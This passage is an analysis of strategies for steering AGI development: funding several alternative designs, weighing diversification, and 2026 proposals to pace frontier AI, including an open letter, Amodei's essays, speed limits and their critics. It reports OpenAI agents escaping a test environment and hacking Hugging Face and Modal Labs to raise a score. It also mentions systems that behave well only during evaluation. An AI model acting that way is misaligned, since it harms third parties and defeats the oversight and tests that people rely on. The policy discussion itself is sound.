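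In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could hold back particular technologies. In a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he argued that technologies and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that, in the long run, only stopping all technological progress would work. He thought attempts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years.

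Delaying a dangerous AGI design by five years could be enough for a safer one to come into use first. Von Neumann's point that the sciences are intertwined is harder to answer, especially for approaches that share most of their methods. A funder could hold back a method used only in brain-like AGI much more easily than one that also improves language models.

### Choosing a winner or keeping several approaches alive

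A funder that doubts its own judgement can support several approaches. Genus and Stirling take Collingridge's work to imply that governments should avoid lavish subsidies for a favourite technology, and should create and preserve alternatives in small, reversible steps. Having several options also reduces the need for detailed forecasts, because people can switch when one disappoints.

Flexibility means giving up economies of scale. That loss is large in AI because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a foundation that divides $50 million among five approaches won't make any of them competitive. But it can fund a few trained researchers, working software and published tests of how the system fails for each approach, so that somebody else could scale it up.

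Those tests are valuable in themselves. Suppose the foundation in the earlier example spends a quarter of its budget on comparing the two paths, and this cuts its chance of error from 30 to 15 percent. If the effect of the remaining money is proportional to the amount, the expected gain is

0.75 × 0.04 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.021 points,

about a third more than the 0.016 points it would get by spending everything on its first choice. The comparison would have to be good enough to halve the chance of error, which is a lot to ask when one of the designs exists only on paper.

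Diversifying approaches to AGI carries a danger that Collingridge's examples mostly lack. A country risks little by keeping an unused type of power station in reserve, but anyone, including people who care less about safety, can use an approach to AGI that one funder keeps alive. Each additional approach is also another way AGI could arrive soon. It therefore makes more sense to preserve approaches that look safer, or about which little is known, than those people have good reason to fear. Byrnes, for instance, would fund research on the brain's drives but not on how the cortex learns.

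The choice also depends on how soon AGI arrives. An approach that needs twenty more years of work can't serve as a fallback if AGI is only a few years away. A funder who expects AGI soon should keep open several options that could be ready in time, such as Scientist AI and different ways of training language agents. Brain emulation makes sense only for someone who thinks AGI may take much longer, or who expects AI systems to do most of the remaining research.

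Backing a single approach is still better when the evidence for it is strong and it can't work without a minimum amount of money. LawZero may be such a case if its design is as safe as its founders hope, because a partly built Scientist AI would be useless.

### Slowing the leaders down

A funder has to worry about 12 days because nobody controls the overall speed of development. If governments or companies could slow the leading approach, alternatives would have more time to mature and steering would be less likely to make AGI arrive sooner.

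On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people signed at first, and the number later passed 1,300. They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

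A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because there was no good use for the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a month of preparation is worth far more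 now than it was three years ago, so losing a month to a badly planned attempt at steering also does far more harm.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

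Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which The Straits Times attributes to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 additional technical staff are moving to work on alignment, security and safeguards.

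In the illustrative calculation, delaying AGI by 60 to 90 days would be worth 0.2 to 0.3 points, or 5 to 7.5 times as much as the steering project. Even 14 days would be worth slightly more than the project. But these figures are upper limits, since engineers and older models would keep working during the wait. They also assume that every company waits. If Anthropic alone slows down, a rival a few weeks behind may get to AGI first.

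### Does slowing down reduce the risk?

More time helps only if people use it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models several rules for slowing AI, each designed to use up a one-year lead over competitors. In one set of calculations, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main estimate, a rule that caps the danger at any given moment raises that chance by 20.1 percentage points.

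This happens because a smaller danger that lasts longer can do more harm in total. A 1 percent monthly risk adds up to about 11 percent over a year, but a 0.6 percent monthly risk adds up to about 17 percent over thirty months. The direction of the effect also depends on how the model scales the danger, so the result is better read as a warning than a forecast. But it does mean Amodei has to defend the claim that safety research on current models is productive enough to justify the time.

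Delay also becomes less valuable as it gets longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an additional year might well lower total risk, but that eventually a year of alignment research will reduce risk by less than other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, add to it. A limit should therefore change as people learn, as *Technology Speed Limits* also recommends. Anthropic's delay works a little like this, because the company says it will extend the delay if its safety work is not ready by January.

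Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, give more weight to the harm delay could do. AI could bring new cures and cheap robotic labour, and a frightened public might push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on data centres. Fist and Khan would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and would encourage companies to move people and computers to safety work and to useful applications such as AlphaFold. This would change the direction of AI as well as its speed. But they also want to extend America's lead, which could mean continuing the work they want to slow.

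### Who would set the pace?

Companies that want to slow down face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slow down. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore wants a law that binds everyone. By early December, eleven weeks after his first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, but Congress had passed nothing.

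Critics distrust Amodei's part in this for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. The November proposals partly address these concerns by giving the government power over Anthropic too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that its strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz still supports Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause.

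David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. He also says it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The objection about costs matters for steering because most alternatives to language models come from small organisations. A law that required LawZero to pay for the same audits as OpenAI could remove a safer competitor. Congress could avoid this by applying the rules only to systems above a certain level of ability, so that small experiments stayed cheap.

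A pacing law could also steer AI towards safer designs without choosing one. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies having to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Under such a rule, a company whose system was easy to check could move ahead sooner than one whose system's reasoning was hidden. Companies would then have a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable or to use components they could verify separately. But the government would need tests that a dangerous system couldn't pass by behaving well only during evaluation, and nobody has such tests yet.
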